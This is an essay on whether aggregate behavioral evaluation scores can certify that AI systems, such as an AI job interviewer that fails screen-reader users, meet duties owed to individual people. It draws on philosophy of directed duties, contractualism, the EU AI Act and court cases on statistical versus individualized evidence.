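# Can aggregate behavioral evaluations certify AI systems whose duties are owed to individuals?

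## Average scores, certificates and duties owed to one person

Aggregate evaluation is the usual way to find out whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is fit for use. Someone runs the system on many cases, marks each result, and reports a rate or an average. Developers publish these figures when they release a system, buyers consult them, and regulators increasingly expect them. But some of the duties that come with using such a system are owed to particular people. An employer who interviews a blind applicant owes her an interview she can take, even if every other applicant had one. Can a score averaged over many people show that an employer has met duties of this kind? The question involves statistics, law and moral philosophy, and it has no agreed answer.

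### An interviewer that is right 98% of the time

Suppose a company has an AI system interview and rate 10,000 job applicants. Auditors review every interview and count an assessment as fair if the rating matched what the applicant could do in the job. They conclude that the system assessed 9,800 applicants fairly and 200 unfairly, for a score of 98%.

An interview system that misjudges 200 applicants gets the same 98% score whoever they are. The errors might be scattered, caused by dropped connections or misheard phrases, with no pattern in whom they affect. Or the 200 might be every applicant who uses a screen reader, the software that reads the contents of a screen aloud for blind people. If the interview page doesn't work with screen readers, the system records long silences and missing answers and marks all 200 down, while nobody else has any trouble.

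If the failures are scattered, about four of the 200 screen-reader users get an unfair assessment, compared with all 200 if the failures are clustered. A larger test would not help the average score distinguish the two systems. Increasing the number of cases from 10,000 to a million would reduce the margin of error from about 0.3 percentage points to about 0.03, but both scores would still settle on 98%, because an average does not depend on which applicants get the unfair assessments.

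The numbers in the example are invented, though the scale is realistic. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel ran a field experiment that randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for real jobs to interviews with human recruiters or AI voice agents. Human recruiters then reviewed the interviews and made the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, and Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Study finds AI matches humans in conducting job interviews* adds that they had stronger early employment outcomes. These results are good evidence about AI interviewing in general, but they are compatible with the interview not working at all for a small group of applicants.

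In practice, too, a single score can hide uneven performance. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) tested 36 language models on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They grouped each benchmark's questions into clusters on which a model behaved alike, then measured how evenly the model's accuracy was spread across the clusters. On some benchmarks the average fairly represented most clusters, while on others a few clusters dominated it. When the researchers removed some of the overrepresented questions, accuracy shifted substantially on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, but held fairly steady on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The study shows that two averages that look equally good can differ considerably in how much unevenness they hide. Because its clusters consist of questions rather than people, it does not measure how often a system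 fails one kind of person.

### How behavior becomes a number, and a number a certificate

A behavioral evaluation treats the system as a black box and examines only what it does. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) recommends this approach for generative AI because such systems are open-ended and can respond differently to the same input, which makes their behavior hard to predict from their design. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) describes evaluation in practice as applying specific metrics to a system's performance on specified tasks and datasets.

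*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) describes four decisions behind an accuracy evaluation. The evaluator picks a metric, decides whether and how to combine it with others, chooses the test cases, and sets the passing score. Each decision involves a judgment about which errors matter. The paper opens with the example of an app for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, with an advertised accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare that a program that always answered "no cancer" could score about as well across the whole population while missing every patient who had it.

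The same decisions shape the interviewer's 98%. Plain accuracy gives an unjust rejection the same weight as an undeserved recommendation, although only the rejection keeps an applicant from getting a job. The choice of test cases matters even more. If the auditors had recruited no one who used a screen reader, the system with the clustered failures would have scored 100%.

Certification lets other people act on the figure. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements, where a specified requirement is a need or expectation that someone has stated. A formal statement that the requirements have been met is an attestation. It is called a certification when an independent third party issues it and a declaration when the provider does. The everyday sense of "certify" covers both. It means to declare, on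 stated evidence, that a system meets a requirement, so that others may rely on it. ISO/IEC caution that this assurance is not by itself a legal guarantee.

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" but doesn't set the level. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, most providers may assess their own systems, provided they document their metrics, the justification for them, and the expected accuracy overall and for "specific persons or groups of persons". These obligations were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment has moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Orrick explains in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026). PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists employment among the uses that the new date covers. Even accuracy for "specific persons" is a rate, so measuring it for the blind applicant would take many decisions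 about her, and she has only one interview.

A score-based certificate can still be true. If the stated requirement is "assesses at least 97% of applicants fairly", then a score of 98% across 10,000 applicants is excellent evidence that the system meets it. The problem arises when a reader takes the certificate to show more than that. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to check whether a developer's tests match its claims. It concludes that a high score on a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but gives little support to the claim that it can reason at graduate level. The gap between "this interviewer is 98% accurate" and "this employer treated its applicants as it was obliged to" is at least as wide. Weidinger and colleagues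 say that current benchmarks, leaderboards and audits together cannot give assurances about performance for different groups of users, and even this criticism concerns groups rather than individuals.

### What it is to owe something to someone

A duty is owed to an individual if breaching it wrongs that particular person and treating other people well cannot make up for the breach. In *What is it to Wrong Someone?*, the philosopher Michael Thompson distinguishes the judgment "X did wrong", which involves one agent and a rule, from "X wronged Y", which relates two agents. In the second, Y has a claim against X, and the failure is something X did to Y. The first judgment can be true without the second. Thompson suggests, for example, that a person who lies to fend off an unjustly prying question has perhaps done wrong but has not wronged the one who pried.

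His main example is Sylvia, who is just ahead of someone else on the waiting list for law school. Killing her for her place would wrong her, and so would killing her to give her organs to five dying patients. Common sense does not regard the five lives as changing what the killer owed her. The duty holds between the two of them, and Thompson writes that the rest of the world is to some extent "closed out". A strict utilitarian would dispute this, but Thompson is describing ordinary moral thought more than refuting anyone.

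"To some extent" is a real qualification, since an employer's duty to a disabled applicant has limits. The law requires a reasonable accommodation, meaning a change she needs in how things are done, unless it would be unduly burdensome. But only the burden of accommodating her counts, so the fair interviews that 9,800 other people received do not reduce the employer's duty to her.

Thompson also discusses an old dispute about why breaking a promise is wrong. John Rawls explained the wrong as the violation of a fair practice from which the promisor has benefited. A. I. Melden and T. M. Scanlon objected that this gives everyone in the practice the same complaint and leaves out the person who received the promise. A company that answers the blind applicant by citing its overall record makes a similar mistake. It responds to a complaint that anyone might bring about the quality of its hiring,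 but not to hers.

Jonker (2020) argues in *Directed Duties and Moral Repair* that the person owed a duty should receive apology and redress when it is breached, and has the power to forgive. So the applicants whom the system treated well cannot forgive the company on behalf of those the system failed.

Courts sometimes reason in the same way. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency had given a written examination to 48 Black and 259 white candidates for permanent posts as supervisors. The Black candidates' pass rate was 54%, about 68% of the white candidates' rate. The agency then promoted 22.9% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones, and argued that this favorable "bottom line" was a complete defense. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to four. It held that the civil rights provision at issue chiefly protects the individual employee, and that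 an employer may not discriminate against some members of a group because it has favored others. The agency could still try to prove that the examination measured skills a supervisor needs. Group figures could still help to start such a case, since the candidates who failed had relied on group pass rates to bring their claim.

### The two statements side by side

Number the applicants from 1 to 10,000. For each applicant *i*, let *r*(*i*) be 1 if the system gave that person what the employer owed them, in their circumstances, and 0 if it did not. The score is then a statement about a sum:

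[*r*(1) + *r*(2) + … + *r*(10,000)] ÷ 10,000 = 0.98

The duty has a different form:

for every applicant *i*, given *i*'s circumstances, *r*(*i*) = 1

The second line abbreviates 10,000 separate requirements, each owed to a different person. Meeting 9,800 of them does nothing for the other 200 people. The standard for scoring a 1 also varies from one requirement to the next, since a spoken interview may be exactly right for a blind applicant and useless to a deaf one. Drawing on a workshop report about generative AI and law, Abdu and Jacobs make the related point that many legal decisions depend on the facts of the case, while machine-learning practitioners define metrics in advance so that they can apply them to every case alike.

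If the auditors scored exactly what the employer owed each applicant, a score of 98% would prove 200 breaches, though it would not identify the people affected. Auditors usually score something else. Applicants have no right to a flawless interview, and a misheard word may be bad luck rather than a breach of duty. If the auditors scored only the accuracy of the ratings, a result of 98% is consistent with 200 breaches or with none. Even a perfect score would not show that the employer will meet its duty to future applicants, whom the certificate is meant to protect, because the next one may have needs that no one in the test had.

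### Three questions and four answers

People who argue about hiring systems can easily misunderstand one another, because "does it work?" may mean any of three things. One is whether the system is good on the whole. If human interviewers would have assessed only 95% of the applicants fairly, the AI interviewer assesses 300 fewer people unfairly, whether its failures are scattered or clustered.

Judging whether the system is fair between groups takes at least two failure rates, one for each group. If failures are scattered, the system fails about 2% of screen-reader users and 2% of everyone else, but if they are clustered, it fails every screen-reader user and no one else. Vendors often make these comparisons for race and sex, and adjust a product until the groups' average results are closer.

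Equal rates across groups do not show whether the system did right by a particular applicant. Take one of the four screen-reader users whom the system failed in the scattered case, and suppose that her software froze the page and no one responded when she reported it. Her group did as well as any other, but her complaint is as strong as it would be if all 200 had shared it. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, made this point in *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software, Algorithms* (2022), a technical assistance document without the force of law. The agency wrote that "each disability is unique" and that a person may lose a job opportunity because of a disability however well other disabled people do on the same assessment. In one of its examples, a memory test in the form of a video game may measure memory accurately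 for most people but still reject a blind applicant with an excellent memory who cannot see the game.

There are four main answers to whether an aggregate evaluation can certify that a system meets its duties to individuals. The first is that population evidence is enough, because every method of approval relies on rates, and a system that fails fewer people gives each person a better chance of being served well. The second is that group statistics can't show whether a system meets its duty to a particular person, because statistical evidence, which concerns how often something happens in a group, differs in kind from individualized evidence about the case in hand. The third is that the measurements are too coarse, and evaluators can fix this by measuring performance for increasingly narrow sets of people and circumstances. The fourth is that evaluators should instead test whether a system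 finds out what a person's circumstances are and responds to them properly.

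## The case for certifying on population evidence

Anyone who refuses to certify an AI system on its score should explain what better evidence would look like. Defenders of population evidence doubt that better evidence exists. Most of their arguments come from people writing about trials, insurance and regulation, not AI interviewers. The arguments still apply easily to AI, and they are stronger than the example of the 200 screen-reader users might suggest.

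### Every witness has an error rate

Most people trust individualized evidence, such as a report from someone who was there, more than a statistic about a group, even when both are equally likely to be right. *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical and Individualized Evidence* (2021) gives the example of a suspect called Alex. It may be acceptable to conclude that Alex is guilty on the word of an eyewitness who is 80% likely to be accurate, but it doesn't seem acceptable if the only evidence is that Alex belongs to a group in which 80% of members are guilty.

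The legal scholar Frederick Schauer thought the contrast between individualized and statistical evidence much weaker than it looks. A witness might pick out the right person 70% of the time in poor light. A juror who didn't see the event has only her testimony and some idea of how often people in her position are right. If they were right only 10% of the time, her testimony would be worth very little, so its weight depends on how often similar witnesses are right on other occasions. *What It Means to Respect Individuality* (Liu and Liang 2020) quotes Schauer's claim that "what appears to be an individualized analysis is simply an aggregate of stereotypes". The paper also gives its own example. Hearing one person call another "sweetie" is a reason to think the two are a couple, but only because people who aren't couples seldom talk that way.

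The auditors who reviewed the 10,000 interviews are in the same position as the juror. An auditor who listens to one recording and judges the interview fair is relying on a sense of what fair interviews are usually like, and auditors also make mistakes at some rate.

In *Legal Proof and Statistical Conjunctions*, the philosopher Lewis Ross (2021) gives a different reason for doubting that statistical evidence is inherently inferior. Ross starts from a much-discussed puzzle in which an unidentified bus injures a pedestrian on a route where one company, Blue, runs 75% of the buses and another, Red, runs the rest. Many people feel that this figure alone should not make Blue pay. Ross then adds tire marks of a kind that 90% of Blue's buses and 5% of Red's would leave, and a hubcap of a type found on 96% of Blue's buses and 2% of Red's. The odds that the bus was Blue's start at 3 to 1. If the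 two features are independent within each fleet, the tire marks multiply those odds by 18 and the hubcap by 48, which gives 2,592 to 1, or a probability of about 99.96%. Every item in the calculation is a frequency, yet it would be hard to deny that the pedestrian has a case. Ross adds that forensic evidence in general works like this. Fingerprint examiners usually declare a match from experience, but fingerprint patterns have frequencies in the population, just as DNA profiles do.

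This is a good reply to anyone who objects to a score merely because it is a frequency. But it helps the certificate less than it seems to, because this particular bus left the tire marks and the hubcap in the road, while a score averaged over 10,000 applicants contains no comparable evidence about the next applicant.

### A license comes before the cases it covers

Defenders can answer that individualized evidence can't exist before a system is used. A court can ask for witnesses and records because it is judging something that has already happened. A regulator deciding in March whether companies may use an AI interviewer can't have witnesses or records of how it treated someone who won't apply until June. If certification required such evidence, regulators could never certify a system before companies used it.

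Other kinds of approval have the same structure. Drug regulators approve a medicine after trials that compare how often patients recover with and without it. Nobody can tell from a trial whether the next patient will recover, and many approved medicines do nothing for some of the people who take them. A driving examiner watches a candidate on a few roads for less than an hour and, based on that sample, lets her drive for decades. Neither approval settles what is owed to a particular person. The doctor must still ask about a patient's allergies and other medicines, and the driver must still stop for the pedestrian in front of her. But few people think these limits make drug trials and driving tests worthless.

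Rules made in advance have to generalize, and Schauer defended the practice in his book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*. His model was insurance, where companies set a driver's premium by the record of similar drivers and most customers accept it. According to *Profiling, Good and Bad*, a Harvard Magazine article about the book, pit bulls accounted for 20 of 28 recorded human deaths from dog bites, although only 1% of American dogs were pit bulls. That makes a pit bull about 250 times as likely as another dog to kill someone. Still, hardly any pit bull ever kills anyone, so a town that restricts the breed will burden the owners of many gentle dogs. Schauer thought that generalizing about groups is sometimes just despite such burdens.

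Lawyers have long been uneasy about punishing people on the basis of generalizations. Schauer and Zeckhauser, in *Regulation by generalization*, trace the worry back to Jeremy Bentham, who coined the term "evidentiary offenses" for acts that are not wrong in themselves but that the law forbids because they often accompany a wrong. Certification avoids most of this difficulty, because a regulator who withholds a certificate over a poor score punishes nobody, and granting one does not involve ruling that any applicant's complaint is false.

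Society can tolerate a drug that fails some patients partly because a doctor is trained and obliged to notice when something is wrong. An AI interviewer may have no one in that position, which weakens the comparison with medicine. In the field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel, human recruiters made the final decisions, but only after the interview, and a recruiter who reviews an interview full of long silences may not realize that the page caused them. The analogy supports certifying the interviewer where a person or system does the doctor's job of noticing problems.

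### Better odds for every applicant

An argument from prior risk goes further and is meant to justify the certificate to each applicant individually. Suppose again that human interviewers would treat 5% of applicants unfairly and the AI interviewer treats 2% unfairly. If the errors fall at random, each applicant's chance of an unfair assessment drops from 5% to 2%. The change improves everyone's prospects without trading one person's interests against another's, so the company could defend it to any applicant by referring only to her own interests.

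Better predictions may help the most disadvantaged people most. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) cite research on pretrial release decisions in New York. Using an algorithm to rank defendants by risk could in principle reduce the number of people jailed by 42% with no increase in crime. The largest benefits would go to African Americans and Hispanics, who made up nine in ten people in jail.

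The natural objection comes from contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon did most to develop. It holds that an act is wrong if any set of rules that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. Each person objects on her own behalf, and nobody may add up many people's small benefits to outweigh one person's serious complaint. So the 9,800 applicants who got a fair interview don't outweigh the 200 who didn't. But it is less clear how to measure a complaint about a risk. If an applicant may complain about what eventually happens to her, a company that interviews thousands of people can be almost certain that someone will have a full-strength complaint. If she may complain only about the risk she ran, her complaint is small, and smaller than the one she would have had against the human interviewers.

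The philosopher Johann Frick defends measuring by prior risk in a 2015 article, *Contractualism and Social Risk*. In one example, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a permanent limp. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 would probably die. Every parent, even one who cared only about her own child, could reasonably choose the second vaccine. Counting complaints at full strength would rule that vaccine out. It would also rule out much of ordinary life, since almost any useful activity kills someone if enough people take part.

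The result changes when the victims are known in advance. If doctors could tell from a genetic test which 1,000 children the second vaccine would fail, giving it would mean certain death for those children, and nobody could justify it to them by pointing to the other 999,000. The same is true of the interview system with clustered failures. If human interviewers treat every applicant unfairly 5% of the time, replacing them with that system cuts the risk to zero for 9,800 applicants and raises it to 100% for the 200 who use screen readers. An applicant who didn't know which group she was in would still face a risk of only 2%. But a blind applicant knows she uses a screen reader, and the company could find out how its page works with her software. The argument from prior risk therefore justifies only errors that no one could have predicted, not errors that a few test runs would have revealed.

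Frick adds another limit. He considers a scheme in which officials draw lots among the children, perform fatal experiments on the losers, and use the results to cure the rest. Before the draw, the scheme improves every child's chances. Frick rejects it because the officials must be able to justify each stage when they carry it out, and once they have drawn a child's name, they cannot justify the experiment to that child. A hiring process also has stages. Perhaps the company could have justified its choice of interviewer to everyone when it bought the system. But when an applicant reports that her page has frozen, the company knows whom the failure affects. Leaving her message unanswered is a further act, and the good odds at the start do not justify it.

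### What an algorithm's records make possible

Besides comparing error rates, defenders of AI systems can also compare how easily an outsider can find out what an AI system and a human interviewer did. Human discrimination is hard to prove, because a manager who turned a woman down may lie about the reason or may not know it. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that algorithms are easier to examine, provided that the law requires the right records. They distinguish the "screener", the program that scores each applicant, from the "trainer", the program that builds the screener from past data. An investigator with access to both can see what data the trainer used and what outcome its designers told it to predict. The investigator can also run the screener again on the same applicant with one feature changed, which nobody can do with a manager.

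Such experiments let an investigator trace a gap in hiring rates to its source. The designers may have chosen a bad outcome to predict or fed the screener inputs that put women at a disadvantage, or the gap may reflect differences in schooling that existed before anyone applied. Reading the code would not be enough, since the only general way to learn what an algorithm will do is to run it. This is a strong reason for behavioral evaluation. A company that replaces its managers with an algorithm, tests it and publishes the results may reveal unfairness that had gone unnoticed for years.

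The proviso about records is important. Kleinberg and colleagues say that without rules requiring companies to store the training data and other components and open them to examination, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. They were also considering algorithms that predict an outcome from an applicant's characteristics. An interviewer built on a language model may respond differently to the same answers on two occasions, so an investigator would have to repeat each run many times and compare the rates. Changing one feature also works only if that feature is an input to the system. The company's files may record only the silences that the broken page produced, with no entry for "uses a screen reader".

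The records that let an investigator compare groups also complicate a case based on rates, because they include each applicant's own interview. A company that keeps them can look up what happened to the blind applicant, so it has less excuse for answering her with an average.

### When a sample can prove thousands of claims

Courts have sometimes accepted statistics in place of evidence about the individual, usually because that evidence no longer existed. Ross discusses two groups of such civil cases in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*. In the first, British workers who had breathed asbestos under several employers developed mesothelioma, a cancer that doctors at the time thought a single fiber could cause. No worker could show which employer's fiber had caused the cancer. Beginning with *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* in 2002, the courts allowed a worker to recover full damages from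 any negligent employer that had materially increased the risk. The second group concerned DES, a drug that many companies had sold to prevent miscarriage and that caused cancer in the daughters of women who took it. About thirty years later, the daughters couldn't tell which company had made their mothers' pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, a California court let them recover damages from each company in proportion to its share of the market.

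A company with 65% of the market would have made the pills that harmed roughly 650 of every 1,000 victims. Under the *Sindell* rule, it pays 65% of the damages in all 1,000 cases, about the same total. Each individual payment is wrong, since the company owed each woman either full damages or nothing. Ross argues that the rule was still just, because the alternative would have left every victim uncompensated, and because a company could avoid liability by showing that the market figures did not reflect its part in the harm.

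Ross wanted to show that statistics shouldn't be banned from court altogether, and the argument for that is strong. Ross doesn't think philosophers who distrust bare statistics are wrong in most cases. The DES companies and the asbestos employers had all been negligent, and the statistics only helped decide which of them should pay. Ross also proposes that when someone could reasonably have prevented a gap in the evidence, that is a reason to make them bear part of the loss. Bus companies, for instance, could fit trackers to their buses. An employer that offers its 98% score as a defense wants the statistics to count against the person with the complaint, even though only the employer could have kept a record of her interview.

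Missing records were also decisive in *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo*, a 2016 US Supreme Court case. Workers at an Iowa pork plant sued for unpaid overtime. Tyson had paid them for time at their workstations, and some of them an extra allowance, but had never recorded how long each one spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Overtime began at 40 hours a week, so those minutes often determined whether a worker had a claim. One expert averaged 744 videotaped observations and arrived at 18 minutes a day for two of the departments and 21.25 minutes for the slaughtering department. A second expert added these averages to each worker's known hours. Over a six-day week, the slaughtering average came to 2.125 hours. A worker in that department with 39.125 hours at the workstation and an hour of allowance therefore had a total of 39.125 + 2.125 − 1 = 40.25 hours, and Tyson owed that person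 overtime for a quarter of an hour. With 38 hours at the workstation and the same allowance, the total was 39.125 hours, and Tyson owed nothing.

The Supreme Court upheld the workers' award because each worker could have relied on the same sample in a separate lawsuit. They did similar work in the same plant under the same pay policy, and Tyson had failed in its duty to keep records. The Court did not set a general rule for or against samples. Justice Thomas, dissenting, pointed out that the average concealed large differences. Some workers had put on their gear at their lockers in about 35 seconds, and others had taken more than ten minutes. Chief Justice Roberts agreed with the majority but foresaw a problem. The jury had awarded $2.9 million where the experts' averages implied $6.7 million, so it must have thought at least one average too high, and no one could tell which. Of the 3,344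 workers, 212 had no claim even on the experts' figures, and slightly lower averages would have eliminated another 282. A court could thus be confident that Tyson had underpaid its workforce without knowing which workers it had underpaid.

Five years earlier, in *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court had reached the opposite result. About 1.5 million women sought to sue Wal-Mart together for sex discrimination in pay and promotion. A lower court had thought it possible to examine the claims of a sample of the women, apply the percentage of valid claims to everyone else, and multiply by the average back pay. The Supreme Court rejected this method, which Justice Scalia called "Trial by Formula". According to SCOTUSblog's *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the four justices who dissented on another issue joined this part of the opinion. Under the statute, an employer owes no back pay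 to a woman it turned down for a lawful reason, and Wal-Mart was entitled to try to prove such a reason in each case. Looking past the totals protected the employer here, although it had helped the employees in *Connecticut v. Teal*.

The two decisions can be reconciled. In *Tyson*, the Supreme Court explained that no Wal-Mart employee suing alone could have won by describing how managers in other stores had treated other women. A sample can substitute for evidence about one person when the people in it shared her situation in the respects that matter to her claim.

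AI changes how often evidence about a group can settle an individual's claim. If Wal-Mart had made all its promotion decisions with one algorithm, the women who sued it would have had a common complaint, and experts could have tested the algorithm once for all of them. The same holds for an AI interviewer that marks down every long silence. But AI also allows a company to treat each person differently where it used to treat everyone alike. An interviewer that improvises its questions has a different conversation with each applicant, so if one applicant says it ignored her request for more time, the other transcripts will do little to settle whether it did.

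Evidence may sometimes show that a group was wronged without showing which of its members were. Suppose tests show that a biased system rejected 600 applicants from a group when an unbiased one would have rejected 500. About 100 people lost out because of the bias, but if the system has a random element, it may be impossible to say which 100. A court could make the company pay for 100 lost opportunities and divide the money equally among the 600. The company would then pay roughly what it should, but most recipients would have lost nothing to the bias, and the rest would receive a sixth of their loss.

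The Supreme Court described a sample as a means of establishing liability or defending against it, so an employer could try to use its score in court. Whether it succeeded would depend on who was in the sample. A court would learn little about whether a blind applicant could take the interview from the results of 9,800 people who don't use screen readers. It would learn much more from 200 people who used her software on the same page, and if all 200 interviews had failed, she could use those results as evidence herself.

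### A claim about risk

Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, asks what statistical evidence is supposed to be evidence of, a question that the large literature on the subject had passed over. Defenders of certification can answer clearly that their figure is evidence of a risk, namely that about 2% of applicants will get an unfair assessment under conditions like those of the test. A buyer can use that figure to choose between products, and a regulator can use it to keep a bad one off the market.

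The same answer obliges them to concede that a blind applicant cannot learn from a score whether the company gave her an interview she could take. She is asking about something that has already happened, and a score of 98%, or even 99.9%, shows only that such failures are rare. The company may have done everything it owed her, but someone would have to look at her interview to find out.

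## The case that group statistics do not reach the individual

Many philosophers and lawyers believe that a frequency is the wrong kind of evidence for a finding about one person, however close to 100% it comes. If they are right, raising a score of 98% closer to 100% would still not show how one applicant fared. Their argument grew out of court cases and starts from a preference that looks irrational.

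### A bus, a witness and a prison yard

*Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* (Sridharan, 2025) presents a version of the puzzle about the unidentified bus. The Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the local buses, the Grey Bus Company runs the rest, and Sal, who was injured, can prove only that a bus hit him. In most civil cases, a claimant only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. Courts generally treat figures like this as insufficient, even though 80% is well over half.

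Now suppose Sal has a witness who says the bus was blue, and who is right about such things 70% of the time. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) point out in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* that courts are willing to rely on her. Gardiner, in *Legal Burdens of Proof and Statistical Evidence*, makes the comparison exact by giving the two companies equal shares of the traffic in the witness case, so that the probability that the bus was blue is 70%. Courts then seem to prefer the evidence that is more likely to mislead them, which philosophers call the proof paradox.

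The problem remains even at higher probabilities. In another of Gardiner's cases, 100 prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack a guard. Security footage shows the other man standing against the wall, refusing to join in, but nobody can identify him. Each prisoner is therefore 99% likely to be guilty, which is above the 90% to 95% that lawyers commonly take "beyond reasonable doubt" to mean. But a court that convicted one prisoner on this basis would have to convict all 100, even though it knows one of them is innocent.

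A Massachusetts court faced this problem in *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), where a woman blamed a bus company for an accident because it held the only franchise for a bus line on that street. She lost, and the court said that at most the "mathematical chances" somewhat favored her. According to *Visualizing Probabilistic Proof* (2015), the legal scholar Laurence Tribe thought such rulings sensible if they mean that a claimant must offer some individualized proof. Schauer's reply that witnesses have error rates too makes the problem harder, because if both kinds of evidence come down to probabilities, it is unclear what the witness adds.

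### Thomson's missing cause

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson thought a witness adds a causal connection. *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson 1986) describes a weaving taxi that forces a Mrs. Smith off the road on a night when six in ten of the taxis in town belonged to Red Cab. If a witness said the taxi looked red, its color would explain the testimony. If Red Cab had thrown its drivers a drunken party that evening, the party would explain the accident. If a drunk Red Cab driver hit a parked car four blocks further on, his drunkenness would explain both crashes. The number of red taxis in town has no such link to the crash.

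Thomson thought statistics could sometimes be individualized evidence. In her example, a man says an employer refused him a job because of his race, and he shows that the racial make-up of its workforce differs widely from that of the local population. She counted these figures because an intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and his rejection.

Thomson argued that a cause can matter even if it doesn't make the claim more probable, because it can provide a guarantee. Suppose Alfred knows that Bert holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery, so Bert has a 95% chance of losing. Alfred tells him, "I know you are going to lose," and Bert throws the tickets away, although a winner without a ticket must wait six months for the prize. Even if Bert loses, he can complain, because Alfred invited him to rely on his word as if he had inside information, when he had only the odds.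 Thomson concluded that people should not invite such reliance unless they are more or less sure of a guarantee, and that they must be surer the more the listener stands to lose. For example, remembering that you put cold chicken in the icebox this morning is enough reason to tell a hungry friend that it is there, but if a mistake would be terrible for the friend, you should get up and look.

Gardiner doubts that causes provide guarantees. A witness may vaguely remember sandals because the thief wore sandals, but that causal connection is hardly a guarantee. Another difficulty is that an honest but mistaken witness would not count as individualized evidence against an innocent man, since he has no guilt that could have caused the testimony. Gardiner also challenges Thomson with a case from Blome-Tillmann (2015), *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*. A venue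 sells ten seats, but 80 people attend because someone left the gate open. Oppy walks past, notices the crowd slipping in, and joins it. The large number of gatecrashers helped to cause his offense, yet it still seems wrong to convict him merely because 70 of the 80 people inside had not paid. Defenders of Thomson can reply that the crowd caused Oppy's crime by giving him cover, whereas the prosecution uses it only as a base rate. That seems right, but a causal link is then enough only if the evidence supports the claim through that link.

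In *The Trouble with Statistical Evidence*, the legal scholar Richard Schmalbeck (1986) argues that the figure of six in ten is unsatisfying because it is a poor estimate, not because it is statistical. He describes an inspector who may refuse a shipment of 10,000 light bulbs if more than 4% are defective. If three of the first 50 bulbs are bad, the estimate is 6%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. Finding 60 bad bulbs in a random sample of 1,000 gives the same estimate but narrows the range to roughly 4.5% to 7.5%, so the inspector can refuse the shipment with confidence. In the taxi case, figures on each company's accidents and usual routes would similarly improve the estimate.

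This may well explain part of the unease about Red Cab, but it can't explain the prison yard, where the count is complete and the 99% figure is as reliable as such a figure can be.

### Would the evidence have been different?

Enoch and colleagues attribute the difference to whether a belief is sensitive, meaning that the person would most probably not have held it if it had been false. Someone with a one-in-a-million lottery ticket can be nearly certain it lost, but would be just as certain if it had won. Someone who checks the winning numbers in a newspaper would probably have read different numbers if the ticket had won. The two bus cases differ in the same way. If a Grey bus had hit Sal, the witness would probably not have said it was blue, but Blue would still run 80% of the buses.

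Enoch and colleagues offer this explanation but deny that courts should care about sensitivity for its own sake. They ask readers to choose between two legal systems for their children, one that convicts only on sensitive evidence and another that convicts fewer innocent people. They argue that choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism about knowledge, because the accused mainly needs the court to be right.

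They think courts should care about incentives instead. John is standing outside a stadium, deciding whether to buy a ticket. If the court relies on crowd figures, it will convict him when 98% of the crowd have sneaked in and clear him when almost everyone has paid, whether or not he pays. The law then gives him no reason to pay. The incentive works only if he would have escaped punishment had he obeyed the law, and a belief's sensitivity depends on the same kind of "what if".

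Gardiner objects that few crimes resemble John's. If Jones doesn't punch Williams on the way home, probably nobody else will, so there will be no crime and no trial. Jones therefore has a reason to behave even if courts accept bare statistics. The incentive argument also seems to miss the point, because people who object to convicting a prisoner on the 99% figure think the conviction wrongs *him*, not that it sets a bad example for other prisoners.

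Blome-Tillmann's gatecrashers are a problem for sensitivity as well. If Oppy had not sneaked in, he would have gone on walking and no court would have convicted him, so a verdict based on the crowd is sensitive after all. False verdicts are a further problem. A false belief automatically fails the test, because the person holds it even though it is false. A court misled by several convincing witnesses would therefore fall short of the standard, even if it had done everything properly. Enoch and colleagues reply that good witness evidence is sensitive and even good statistical evidence is not. This suggests using sensitivity to compare kinds of evidence rather than to grade each verdict, and it holds up fairly well in that role.

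### Errors that call for an explanation

Martin Smith says that evidence gives "normic support" to a claim when the claim could be false only if something abnormal had happened. If a witness said the bus was blue and it turned out to be grey, everyone would want to know what went wrong. Perhaps the light was poor, or she was lying. If the court had relied on Blue's 80% share of local buses, there would be nothing to explain, because one local bus in five is grey. Gardiner discusses Smith's account, as does Ross in *Recent Work on the Proof Paradox*.

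Smith's proposal has an advantage over sensitivity because evidence can give normic support to a false claim, so a court can convict an innocent person and still meet the standard. But Gardiner points out an odd consequence. Grass is green in any normal situation, so the fact that polar bears have elongated hind paws would count as normic support for the claim that grass is green. Enoch and colleagues add that it is unclear what makes an error call for explanation, and that an inexplicable mistake hurts its victim no more than an ordinary one.

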